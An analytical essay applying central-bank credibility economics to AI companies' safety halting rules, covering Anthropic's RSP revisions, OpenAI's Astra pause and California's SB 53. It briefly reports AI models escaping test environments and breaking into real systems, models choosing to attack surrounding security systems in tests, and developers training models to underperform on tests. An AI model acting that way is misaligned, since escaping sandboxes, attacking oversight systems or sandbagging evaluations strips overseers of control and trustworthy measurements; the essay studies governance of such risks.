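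Some economists doubt that central banks have to fall into this trap. McCallum (1995), in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence*, argues that an unbound central bank can simply keep average inflation low while still responding to booms and recessions. Mervyn King, then the Bank of England's chief economist, reached a similar conclusion by assuming that central bankers do not want output above normal, as McCallum (1996) explains. King's conclusion follows from the formula, in which inflation is zero when k is zero. McCallum's own position is harder to test. Inflation did fall and stay low in many countries from the early 1990s, but governments were making their central banks more independent at the same time, so it is hard to separate the effect of good sense from that of better institutions.

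### A constructed example

The same problem can arise with an AI model, as in this invented example with illustrative numbers. A development team preparing a model for a safety test can pay 2 beforehand for safeguards that would remove the danger. Without them, releasing the model would cause an expected harm of 6, and halting its release would cost 10 in lost sales, delay and late repairs. The team would bear the costs of the safeguards and the halt, while the harm would fall on other people. The oversight body counts everyone's losses equally.

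Suppose test day arrives and the team has no safeguards. Releasing the model would mean a loss of 6 and halting it a loss of 10, so a body that minimises the loss on the day releases it. The team foresees this and doesn't pay for safeguards, so the loss is 6. If the halt were certain, the team would pay 2 for safeguards to avoid losing 10. The body would then have no reason to halt, and the loss would be 2. A believable threat therefore reduces the loss by 4, although carrying it out would increase the loss by 4 compared with giving way.

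If the team would bear the whole cost of a halt, which is 10, a one-in-five chance of a halt is enough to justify spending 2 on safeguards. If the company spreads that cost so that the team bears only 3, the chance has to be two in three. A company can therefore weaken a safety body by protecting its managers from the consequences of missing a launch.

In this respect the example is closer to the flood plain than to inflation, because the team and the body want different things. If the harm fell on the team, it would buy the safeguards without any threat. The example also assumes that the safeguards could have been prepared in advance. If they couldn't, releasing the model at an expected harm of 6 would be the better decision, and a halt would waste 4. So a safety body that gives way has not necessarily made a mistake, even when the danger is real.

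OpenAI's training pause of August 2026 turned out differently from the example, presumably because the company judged that continuing without safeguards would be worse than waiting for them. Time inconsistency is a problem only when a halt is worse than the danger it prevents, and many halts won't be.

### Reputation as a substitute for binding

A central bank that cannot bind itself may still keep its promises so that people will believe it next time. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, suppose that people trust the bank as long as it did what they expected in the previous period. If it breaks a promise, they expect high inflation for one period and then trust it again. The bank compares its immediate gain from breaking the promise (the "temptation") with the discounted loss from being distrusted later (the "enforcement").

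With the numbers in the table, the temptation is 8 − 5.33 = 2.67, and a period of distrust adds 12 − 8 = 4 to the bank's loss. The bank keeps its promise if it gives the next period at least two-thirds of the weight it gives the present. Barro and Gordon use a slightly different loss function, in which the temptation at zero inflation is always larger than the enforcement. Their bank can't sustain zero inflation, but it can sustain a rate between zero and the rate under discretion, and that rate is closer to zero the more the bank cares about the future.

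Similarly, in the constructed example, the body loses 4 more by holding firm against an unprepared team than by releasing the model. If this convinces every later team, the body loses 2 instead of 6 on each later model, a gain of 4. Because the body discounts the future, one later model does not quite make up for the initial loss, but two do unless it discounts steeply. A body that expects to oversee many similar models therefore has a good reason to accept the larger loss from one halt.

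Barro and Gordon admit that they cannot say how long distrust would last, and different answers give different results. In 1985 the economists David Backus and John Driffill avoided this difficulty by assuming that people do not know whether an official hates inflation or only pretends to. A pretender has a reason to act tough, because the first lapse reveals the pretence. Similarly, a team that sees a one-in-five chance of facing a truly unbending body will pay for its safeguards, and the body never has to show which kind it is, although a single release on test day can end the uncertainty for good.

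Reputation works poorly when a body is tested only once, because nobody can punish a broken promise if there is no next time. The same problem arises over several tests if everyone knows which will be the last. No one expects the body to hold firm in the last test, so it has no reputation to protect in the one before, and so on back to the first. Barro and Gordon note this and assume that their game has no known end. A game that might end at any time has a milder version of the problem, because the chance of ending makes the future count for less. A committee that the company may soon abolish, or a chair about to retire, therefore has less reason to take a loss now. Uncertainty about the official's character can keep some promises credible even when the end is known.

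Rising stakes can make the body more or less likely to give way. If the losses from harms, safeguards and halts all grew at the same rate, later models would matter more, and the body would have a stronger reason to protect its reputation. It is more likely to give way when the losses from halts grow faster than the others. Suppose the loss from a halt rises from 10 to 30 in the constructed example and nothing else changes. The body would then lose 24 more by holding firm than by releasing the model, and it would need more than six later models to recover the difference.

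A body's record of halts that sacrificed little is also a poor guide to what it will do when a halt would sacrifice a lot. In one version of Barro and Gordon's model, the central bank deliberately builds up credibility when surprise inflation would bring little benefit, then uses it up in wars and other emergencies. That may be sensible for a central bank, but a safety body that did the same would be strict about minor AI models and lenient about the one that mattered most. The two delays that OpenAI's safety committee obtained do not show whether it is such a body.

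Reputation works entirely through what happens after a promise is broken, so it works worst when the harm cannot be undone. A central bank that breaks its word causes a bad year or two, and then it can earn trust again. If a released model helps someone start an epidemic, the committee's loss of standing does nothing for the victims, and there may be no comparable decision left to apply the lesson to. Distrust also depends on someone noticing the broken promise. If a company quietly resumes internal use of a model, outsiders have no reason to change what they expect.

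### Three causes that look alike

When a company lifts a halt early, outsiders usually see a short statement about progress on safety and a new release date. The reversal may come from time inconsistency, new information, or a change in who holds power, and each calls for a different remedy.

With time inconsistency, the same people see the same danger. They release the model despite an expected harm of 6 because the team has already made its choice about safeguards and the threat can no longer influence it. With new information, the test might show that the expected harm is 1 instead of 6. Lifting the halt is then right, and someone who had known this from the start would not even have put 2 into safeguards. With a shift of power, new members might give the harm only a quarter of the weight their predecessors did. They count it as 1.5, which is less than the 2 needed for safeguards, so they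 would never have wanted the threat at all.

One way to separate the first two is to ask whether the body would have agreed, before the team made its choice, to lift the halt in these circumstances. It would have agreed to a clause lifting the halt if the danger proved smaller, but not to one lifting it as soon as the halt caused large losses, since every halt does and the team would have relied on the clause. A rival's launch is harder to classify because it increases the losses from waiting and may also change how much danger the halt prevents.

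Kydland and Prescott distinguish their problem from the one in earlier work by Robert Pollak, in which successive generations want different things. But they point out that a change of administration affects expectations immediately. A team that expects a more lenient board in the spring may skip its safeguards this winter, even if the present board is firm.

The remedies for time inconsistency make it harder or less attractive to lift the halt later. For example, a body can follow a binding rule, rely on its reputation, or have members who weigh the harm more heavily than most people do, as Kenneth Rogoff proposed for central banks. If the body wants to lift the halt because of new information, these remedies can make matters worse by preventing a justified release. An escape clause helps in that case, provided the body wrote the conditions in advance and an outsider can check them.

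Neither kind of remedy offers much protection against a shift of power. New members may welcome a reputation for releasing models quickly, and a strict official cannot help once replaced. Secure terms and limits on who can dismiss members are more relevant, though they also protect members who are wrong. Longer terms alone would not have preserved the OpenAI board's November 2023 decision, because the directors who made it reversed it themselves.

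Of the three reasons, only new information sounds respectable, so a company will nearly always give that as its reason, and sometimes it will be the real one.

### Does delegation only move the problem?

Giving the decision to someone who will not be tempted does not help if the company can freely take it back. Suppose the company in the constructed example sets up a committee that is certain to halt an unprotected model. On test day, the company's board still loses 10 from a halt and 6 from a release, so it will dissolve the committee if it can do so without a penalty, and the team knows this. McCallum made the same objection to contracts between governments and central banks, which he said "merely relocate" the problem. A government that cannot keep a promise about inflation may also be unable to keep a promise about who decides inflation. Nothing suggests that a veto would have made Google's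 short-lived AI ethics council harder to abolish.

Jensen (1997), in *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*, turned the objection into a formal model. The government announces a penalty that its central banker will pay for inflation, and workers and firms then agree on wages. Next the government may change the penalty, at a cost that rises with the square of the change. Finally the banker sets inflation. Rotondi (2000), in a reply also titled *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*, restates the result. In the notation used above, with c for the weight of the cost of changing the penalty, inflation is

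π = λak / (1 + c(1 + λa²)²)

If the penalty can be changed freely, c is zero and inflation is 2, the same as if the government had never delegated. Inflation falls to 0.62 when c is 1 and to about 0.09 when c is 10. It reaches zero only if c is infinite, which no real arrangement can offer. Partial protection is still worthwhile by this measure, since a modest c removes most of the excess inflation.

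Jensen's second result is more discouraging. When the government can also rely on its reputation, a cost of changing the penalty makes the ideal policy harder to sustain. In the running example, a government that sets inflation itself can keep it at zero if it gives the next period at least 67 per cent as much weight as the present one. With delegation and c at 1, the minimum rises to 87 per cent. Delegation reduces the gain from breaking the promise, but it reduces the punishment by even more, because the distrust that follows leads to much lower inflation than it would without delegation. Bilbiie (2006) later defended a similar conclusion in *Deus ex machina*, that the best form of delegation itself requires the ability to commit.

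The infinite cost in Jensen's model arises because the cost rises with the square of the change. A very small change carries almost no cost, so the government always makes one. A halt on release is closer to a yes-or-no decision. In the constructed example, the board gains 4 by dissolving the committee and releasing the model, so any fixed cost above 4 will stop it. Susanne Lohmann's work on central banks uses a fixed cost of this kind. But a board can also weaken a halt gradually, by shortening it by a week or exempting internal testing. If a company requires a difficult procedure only for abolishing its committee, the board can still take this easier route, so protection against small changes matters too.

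Several economists reply to McCallum that undoing a delegation is often slow. Persson and Tabellini, whom Rotondi quotes, observe that the institution has to be hard to change only while existing wage contracts last. Kydland and Prescott saw a benefit in laws that take effect only after a delay, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences. At an AI company, changing the committee's powers would have to take longer than the period from the team's decision about safeguards to the end of any halt. If the board had to give a year's notice before changing those powers, and a model went from design to release in six months, the board could eventually abolish the committee, but not in time to rescue a particular launch. The notice period would also delay fixing a committee that was working badly.

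Undoing a delegation can also require several parties to agree. Giordani and Spagnolo (2001), in *Constitutions and Central Bank Independence*, argue that political institutions can slow the renegotiation of a delegation, make it less rewarding or prevent it altogether. They give the European Central Bank as an example of a credible delegation. Its independence rests on a treaty that no single government can amend. The protection depends on the parties having different interests, so three boards with the same members and investors would offer little more protection than one.

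Publicity is a more disputed safeguard. Some economists found that delegation can work if its terms are public, even when people cannot perfectly observe what the official does. Jensen objected that this assumes the terms are never changed in secret, and Obstfeld and Rogoff warned that a government could privately compensate its central banker for allowing inflation. The equivalent in a company would be a private understanding with the committee's chair, which a published charter would not reveal. Publicity therefore protects the formal rules better than the decisions people make under them.

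The official's own reputation can also help. Jensen considers only the government's reputation, whereas Rotondi lets the central banker build one independently and finds that making the delegation very hard, but not impossible, to undo may then be enough. Tucker (2016) argues in *How Can Central Banks Deliver Credible Commitment and Be "Emergency Institutions"?* that delegation delivers commitment only if the officials' own standing depends on achieving the goal, which is one reason he thinks central banks need to be transparent. Members of a safety committee that works in secret have less to lose, since the public cannot connect them with a decision to halt or to give way.

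*How Delegation Improves Commitment* (Perino, 2008) accepts McCallum's premise but finds a limit to it. In the paper, a government promises to pay a firm for a project but is tempted to refuse once the firm has finished. Writing the promise into law costs money, and breaking it costs the same amount again. If the right payment is known from the start, giving the decision to an official adds nothing, as McCallum said. But if the project may turn out to be worth more or less than expected, the official can adjust the payment when there is a good reason. This makes legal protection less of a burden, so the government is willing to put more of it in place.

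AI models resemble the uncertain project, since nobody knows in advance how dangerous the next one will be. So a company might accept stronger protection for a committee that can respond to evidence than for a rigid promise to halt. However, Perino assumes that the official does not share the government's temptation to break its word. Committee members who hold company shares, or who need the company's goodwill to be reappointed, may share the company's temptation.

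## Is a fixed halting rule stronger than case-by-case judgement?

A company that doubts its own resolve can write down in advance when it will halt. For example, it might promise to stop training any model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon until it has a filter to block such help. Economists have argued for almost a century about whether officials should follow fixed rules or use discretion, judging each case on its merits.

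### Arguments for rules and for discretion

Outsiders can check whether a company has kept to a rule. If the company has published a test and the safeguards it requires, an auditor needs to know only whether the model passed the threshold and whether the safeguards are in place, whereas a promise to act responsibly requires the auditor to judge the whole decision. Kydland and Prescott recommended simple, easily understood rules so that everyone would notice when an official departed from them.

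A fixed rule also leaves less to bargain over when a model is due to launch. A manager who wants to launch can usually find a reason to treat the model as an exception, such as a large customer waiting for it or a rival about to launch. A committee with discretion has to answer each of these arguments. Under a rule, the manager has to either finish the safeguards or persuade the company to change the rule for every model, which other people will notice.

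But rules deal badly with unforeseen dangers. Anthropic's RSP once listed cyberattacks as a capability under assessment, though not as a formal risk category. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company removed the reference in February 2026, and suggest that it may have thought cyberattacks unlikely to cause a catastrophe. That summer, models from several companies, including Anthropic, escaped their test environments and in some cases broke into real systems. In November Anthropic held back a model partly because, without better safeguards, it was more likely to take unauthorised actions such as hacking. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) mentions no rule that required the delay.

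Rules also depend on measurement, and a threshold that decides whether a model ships gives people a reason to keep the model's score below it. They can test less thoroughly, define the threshold narrowly, or train the model to do badly on the test. A body with discretion can ignore a score it doesn't believe.

The constructed example can show when a fixed rule is worthwhile. In that example, building safeguards means a loss of 2 and prevents an expected harm of 6, while a halt means a loss of 10. Suppose that for some models nobody can build the safeguards in time. Under a fixed rule, the loss is 2 when safeguards are possible, because the team builds them, and 10 when they are not, because the halt goes ahead. A body with discretion releases the model in both cases, and the loss is 6. The rule is better on average if safeguards are possible for more than half of the models. If the expected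 harm were 9, more than one model in eight would be enough. If it were above 10, a body with discretion would halt anyway, and the rule would add nothing.

### Why central banks settled on targets

In 1960 Milton Friedman proposed that the central bank increase the money supply by a fixed percentage every year, whatever the state of the economy. Several central banks adopted targets for money growth in the 1970s, but the link between money and inflation weakened as banks and their customers changed how they held money. Volcker dropped his strict control of money growth for this reason. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, had warned in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials use it for control. Tests of AI models can fail in the same way, because a developer can train a model to do well on a test without making it safer.

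In 1993 the economist John Taylor published a rule that responds to the state of the economy:

i = π + 0.5y + 0.5(π − 2) + 2

Here i is the central bank's interest rate, π is inflation and y is the output gap, all in per cent. When inflation is 2 and output is normal, the rate is 4. If inflation rises to 4, the rate rises to 7, so borrowing becomes more expensive even after allowing for inflation. However, nobody observes the output gap directly. Athanasios Orphanides, then at the Federal Reserve, showed in 2001 that the rule produces quite different rates from the figures officials had at the time than from later revisions. If officials think output is 4 per cent below normal when it is actually normal, the rule sets the rate 2 percentage points too low. Taylor did not want central banks to follow the formula mechanically.

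New Zealand took a different approach in 1990, and many countries followed. The central bank has a published inflation target but is free to choose the interest rate to meet it. Ben Bernanke, later chair of the Federal Reserve, and Frederic Mishkin called this "constrained discretion". In Britain the government sets the target, currently 2 per cent. If inflation misses it by more than one percentage point, the governor of the Bank of England must write an open letter explaining why and what the bank will do. The bank can therefore respond to an unexpected shock without breaking a promise, and the public can still see whether it is doing its job.

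This arrangement works for central banks because a separate statistics office measures inflation every month and a bad decision usually shows up within a year or two. An AI safety body has no such figure, only the company's own estimate of the risk. For outsiders to check its promises, a company has to write rules about things they can observe, such as test results and safeguards. But these are only means to safety, and central banks abandoned rules about means because they worked badly.

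### Anthropic's pause commitment, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic was the first AI company to publish a policy of this kind, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), on 19 September 2023. The RSP consisted of if-then commitments, under which a model that passed a certain capability level would require a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-3, for instance, was mainly meant to stop people with modest resources from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it did not yet know what they should contain. If the company couldn't meet the required level in time, it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models", which covered both training and release.

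The commitment had some success without ever causing a pause. In May 2025 Anthropic activated ASL-3 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Anthropic (2026) credits the RSP with pushing it to develop better filters. Holden Karnofsky helped to devise such policies in 2023 and later led the revision of Anthropic's. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), he says he believes the company would not have made its models so hard to misuse without something very like the RSP, because the work needed help from many departments with other priorities. A halting rule should work this way, with the threat of a pause leading the team to prepare its safeguards in time to avoid one.

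Anthropic also loosened the rule. In October 2024 it extended the maximum interval between rounds of testing from three months to six, after finishing one round three days late. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it excluded theft by sophisticated insiders from the ASL-3 security standard. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* gives a reason for each change. The company argued, for example, that outsiders were more likely to misuse a model by tricking its filters than by having an employee steal it. These reasons are plausible, but the company was changing its obligations just as they were about to apply.

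On 24 February 2026 version 3.0 removed the general commitment to pause. The table compares the main versions.

| Version | When Anthropic would delay or pause | Allowance for rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | It cannot meet the safety level that a model requires | It might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor close to causing a global catastrophe |
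| 2.0, October 2024 | A model passes a capability threshold without the required safeguards | It might lower its safeguards if another developer passes the threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones |
| 3.0, February 2026 | It has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and either has a clear lead or has strong evidence that all such rivals have contained the risk | It makes no commitment to delay outside these two cases |
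| 3.4, July 2026 | The same two cases, but it would "strongly consider pausing" in others | The same |

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do whatever other companies do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company kept its ASL-3 protections, but protection against theft by government hackers became a recommendation. It also began publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists goals it describes as "not hard commitments", and a Risk Report every three to six months. The reports assess the overall danger and explain why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify it. They can cover models that only employees use. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate. The board and the LTBT must also approve the report if it relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway.

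An outsider would find it hard to enforce the two remaining commitments to delay. Anthropic counts as being in the lead only if it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) admits that the company will often lack the information to know whether the conditions apply and will have to use its best judgement.

Anthropic has since revised the policy four times. In April 2026 it added what it called a clarification, saying that it could still pause in cases the RSP did not cover. In July it changed the threshold for automated AI research for the second time in four months, so that a model would not pass if AI tools were only offsetting a slowdown from other causes. Anthropic said that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Since a model is now "highly capable" only if it passes this threshold, each redefinition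 changes when the remaining commitments to delay take effect.

### Why Anthropic gave up the commitment

Anthropic's first reason was that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the one that paused could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

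Anthropic had also hoped that when a model reached a dangerous level, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. It wrote that by 2026 policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and discussion of safety had made little progress at the US federal level. Anthropic might also need safeguards that no company could provide alone. The research organisation RAND had concluded that protecting a model from the most capable governments was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

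The thresholds turned out to be unclear. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but these tests didn't show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

Karnofsky argues that a severe penalty made this ambiguity more harmful. If declaring that a model has crossed a threshold could force a company to pause for years, its staff have a strong reason to conclude that it hasn't. They may then be less candid about the danger, both with the public and with themselves. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the revision, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out confidently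 was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". The incentive to avoid a pause could distort a decision like this, though the announcement doesn't show that it did.

Karnofsky prefers goals that are ambitious but achievable. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the higher thresholds within two years, and he saw no way to protect a model from government hackers by then without pausing development or slowing it almost as much. In the terms of the constructed example, he thinks safeguards are impossible for many of the models that matter most, so a rigid rule would mostly produce expensive halts. He would still consider a pause in some circumstances, but doubts that anyone can define them well enough in advance.

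Some evidence suggests that non-binding goals can work. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October 2026 the company finished building an automated system for finding weaknesses in its filters, almost three months before the target date. But the company had chosen a goal it was moderately confident of reaching, whereas a halting rule is needed when a model is ready before its safeguards are.

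### Can a company commit to a rule that it can rewrite?

Critics replied that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the conditions whenever they become inconvenient. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company "to a mast". Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), also quotes an earlier exchange in which someone complained that the RSP was unclear about when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, answered that the conditions were "very clear" and accused the critic of not having read the policy. After the revision, Hubinger said he had meant only that the policy stated its lines clearly, not that they would never move.

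Karnofsky replies that the policy was never meant to produce a voluntary pause on its own. He wanted it to make companies prepare safeguards, give regulators practices to copy, and build agreement about the risks. METR's original 2023 proposal for such policies suggested an escape clause in case less careful developers rushed ahead, and Karnofsky had recommended similar clauses in his writing. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the RSP. Karnofsky concedes that the original RSP gave too strong an impression of a unilateral commitment, and he wishes it hadn't. Habryka accepts that Karnofsky had always described the commitment as weaker than other employees did.

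The old escape clause doesn't fully justify the change. Version 2 allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards only if another developer had passed the threshold or was about to, on the reasoning that Anthropic's own model would then add little to the danger. Anthropic would also have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. It did not use this clause, and by its own account the situation it feared had not arisen. It amended the policy instead, which it could do without meeting any of these conditions. Williams and Freund explain that the company used to start from strong safeguards and lower them if rivals did worse, but now starts from weaker ones and strengthens them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

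The critics also disagree about what Anthropic should have done. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that the company should be accountable for breaking a promise. Mowshowitz prefers an open change to a quiet one just before a launch. Williams and Freund initially viewed the change negatively but became more positive, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause and partly because the Risk Reports reveal more about models in internal use. They still worry that other companies will weaken their policies without publishing anything comparable.

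Karnofsky is probably right that Anthropic would have abandoned the old commitment under enough pressure, and a rule that everyone expects a company to abandon does little good. But the critics are right that people relied on the promise to pause. Some judged the company by it, and some employees defended the company because of it. A later promise from Anthropic will persuade fewer of them, even if the company means it.

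By the end of November 2026, Anthropic had voluntarily paused the general release of new models until it could improve its filters against misuse, limited the internal use of one model while it strengthened monitoring, and delayed pretraining. Discretion has therefore produced several halts and the old rule none, although the company had stronger models and more frightening incidents to respond to in 2026. These halts are still a limited test. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's shares rose on the news. Mowshowitz had promised to admit that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost, and it is not clear that the halts meet that condition yet. Amodei describes the recent steps as voluntary and says the company hopes "to formalize" them "over time", so Anthropic may be moving back towards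 rules.

### OpenAI's rule at the critical threshold

OpenAI did apply its rule. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, allowed the company to release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and to develop it further only if that risk was "high" or lower. In 2025 the company replaced these scores with two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it.

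OpenAI promised to halt at the Critical threshold only until it had specified adequate safeguards, so it controlled the condition for ending the halt. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the new version, had already pointed out that these safeguards were missing. The rule is also not applied by an independent body. According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject the recommendation, and the SSC oversees their decisions.

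In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI also reserves the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It says it would first confirm that the risk had really changed and would announce the adjustment publicly. Like the exception in version 2 of Anthropic's policy, this allows a careful company to relax its safeguards in response to a careless rival.

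On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a forthcoming model, had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. A model reaches this threshold if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) shows that the company paused the internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements, rather than stopping all development. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20 per cent.

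On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. It released the model two days later (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). Within four weeks of the first announcement, the company had specified the missing safeguards, put them in place and judged them sufficient.

OpenAI's own tests suggest that the delay improved Astra. In one test, models were given very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. The older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack in 56 per cent of cases when its usual safeguards were off, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5 per cent of disguised requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for the older model.

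Because the threshold was published, OpenAI also had to make its decision publicly. Otherwise, it could have strengthened its security without telling anyone how dangerous Astra might be. But the rule did not set the length of the halt or the standard for the safeguards. OpenAI decided both while it had a finished model waiting.

### When the law penalises a broken promise

California's SB 53 changes the incentives by making some published policies enforceable. Since January 2026, the largest AI developers have had to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If a developer breaks its own framework, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. That is small compared with the revenue from a leading model, but a lawsuit could also reveal internal documents and embarrass the company before its investors.

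The penalty makes an existing promise more believable, but it also gives companies a reason not to make new ones. A company that promises to stop training at a stated threshold may one day have to choose between losing months of work and breaking the law. It would have little to fear from the attorney general if it promised only to weigh the risks carefully. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they take risks and safeguards into account when they decide whether to use or release a model, but it doesn't require them to promise a halt.

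The December 2025 study of twelve companies' frameworks gave low scores for pausing policies, which showed that most developers had little in the way of halting rules to weaken. The law may discourage them from adding a clear rule more than it leads them to remove one.

Anthropic dropped its pause commitment less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, but the timing is weak evidence that it was avoiding liability. Karnofsky says he began pushing for the change in February 2025, about seven months before the law passed. The company also gave other reasons that would have applied without the law.

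The effect of SB 53 also depends on which document it covers. Anthropic meets its legal obligations through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework and keeps the RSP as a voluntary policy. OpenAI has its Preparedness Framework and a narrower Frontier Governance Framework, from May 2026. A company with two documents can put its ambitions in one and its enforceable promises in the other. Keeping them separate can be legitimate, since the law defines catastrophic risk in its own way. But a promise to halt gains little from SB 53 if it appears only in a document the law doesn't cover.

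SB 53 also doesn't stop a company from changing its framework, though the company must publish any significant change, with a justification, within 30 days. A developer that wants to release a model can therefore lower its standard first and comply with the new one. If it does this openly and gives a reason, the attorney general can't act against it, as they could if it had ignored the original standard.

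### The routes that remain open

A fixed rule is most useful when an executive wants to override it and release a model without the required safeguards, because doing so breaks a published promise and can bring a penalty under SB 53. A rule also gives some protection when new people take over, because they have to change it before they can act differently. It does less to stop a company from evading the rule, since somebody still has to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgement calls about how to interpret the policy.

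The easiest way around a fixed halting rule is to rewrite it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company can publish a new version on the day it takes effect. Karnofsky objects that the company could not really revise the policy at any time, because version 3 took about a year of effort. But that year went into drafting the policy and persuading colleagues, and a company in a hurry might do less of both.

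A company could close much of this gap by applying any looser rule only to models whose training begins after it publishes the change. It could still correct a bad rule, but it could not use the new rule to release the model that prompted the change.

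## Would stricter appointees keep a halt in place?

A halting rule gives little protection if the company rewrites the rule when it wants to release a model. The alternative is to let an official decide case by case, and to appoint someone who would choose to halt even without a rule. Economists call such an official conservative, meaning cautious. The official is chosen for giving more weight to the long-run danger than the person making the appointment does.

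### Rogoff's central banker

Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, showed that society can gain by appointing a central banker who gives stable inflation more weight, relative to employment, than society does. Such a banker is less tempted to create surprise inflation. Workers and firms know this, so they agree to smaller pay rises. Nobody has to bind the banker to a promise, because the banker will still want low inflation once pay is set.

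Two additions to the inflation model show how this works. Let w be the number of times more heavily the banker weighs inflation than society does, and let s be a shock to output, such as a jump in oil prices:

y = a(π − πe) + s

banker's loss = wπ² + λ(y − k)²

Workers and firms agree on wages first, and then the bank sees the shock and chooses inflation. Average inflation is λak/w, so doubling w halves it. But a strict banker does less to cushion shocks. When output falls, a banker with society's preferences lets prices rise a little to support employment, while a strict one accepts more of the fall.

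The table uses the same numbers as before (λ = 0.5, a = 1, k = 4) and shocks with a standard deviation of 4.

| Banker | Average inflation | Output gap after a shock of −4 | Society's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares society's preferences (w = 1) | 2 | −2.7 | 17.3 |
| Weighs inflation 2.7 times as heavily | 0.74 | −3.4 | 14.6 |
| Cares only about inflation | 0 | −4 | 16 |

The best banker for society in this example is the one in the middle row. A banker slightly stricter than society is always an improvement, because even a little extra strictness lowers average inflation and barely worsens the response to shocks. That response was already what society wanted, and small departures from a best choice do little harm. A banker who cares only about inflation is too strict for a similar reason. When inflation is zero, a little of it does almost no harm, and the jobs it could save in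 a recession are worth more than that harm. Rogoff therefore concluded that the ideal weight on inflation is large but finite. With a standard deviation above about 4.9, society would do better with a banker who shared its preferences than with one who cared only about inflation.

### How strict is strict enough?

In the constructed example, building safeguards causes a loss of 2, releasing a model without them causes an expected harm of 6, and halting that release causes a loss of 10. A member who multiplies the harm by more than 1.67 counts it as more than 10 and will halt the release, so the development team builds the safeguards beforehand.

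A little strictness achieves nothing here, unlike in Rogoff's model. A member who multiplies the harm of 6 by 1.5 counts it as 9 and still releases the AI model, as an ordinary member would. The strictness required also rises with the loss from a halt. If that loss grows to 15, the member has to multiply the harm by more than 2.5. Someone strict enough to halt last year's model may therefore release this year's, without having become less strict, because the company now earns more from each release.

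Too much strictness is wasteful when safeguards fail for reasons nobody could have prevented. Suppose this happens at the last moment for one model in ten, and that halting would then lose 30 because the new model fixes a flaw that attackers are exploiting in the old one. With an ordinary member, the team never builds safeguards and the average loss is 6. With a member who counts the harm from an unprotected release at double, the team always builds them. If they fail, the member still releases the model, because the doubled harm is 12 and halting would lose 30. The average loss is then 2.6. A member who counts the harm at six times its actual size would halt even in the emergency, raising the average loss to 5. A fixed rule against releasing unprotected models would have the same result.

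A strict member with limits can therefore do better than an ordinary member or a fixed rule, but only if the team knows how strict the member is before it decides on safeguards.

### Paying officials for the outcome

Walsh (1995), in *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers*, proposed changing the official's incentives instead of looking for someone with unusual preferences. The government appoints a banker who shares society's preferences and penalizes the banker for each percentage point of inflation. In the running example, the right penalty is 4 per point. This exactly offsets the constant temptation to push output above normal and leaves the response to shocks unchanged. Average inflation is zero and society's loss is 13.3, lower than for any banker in the table.

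In *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*, Lars Svensson reached the same result with an inflation target. The government sets the bank's target below the inflation rate it wants, by the amount it expects the bank to overshoot. In the example, a target of −2 would make inflation average zero.

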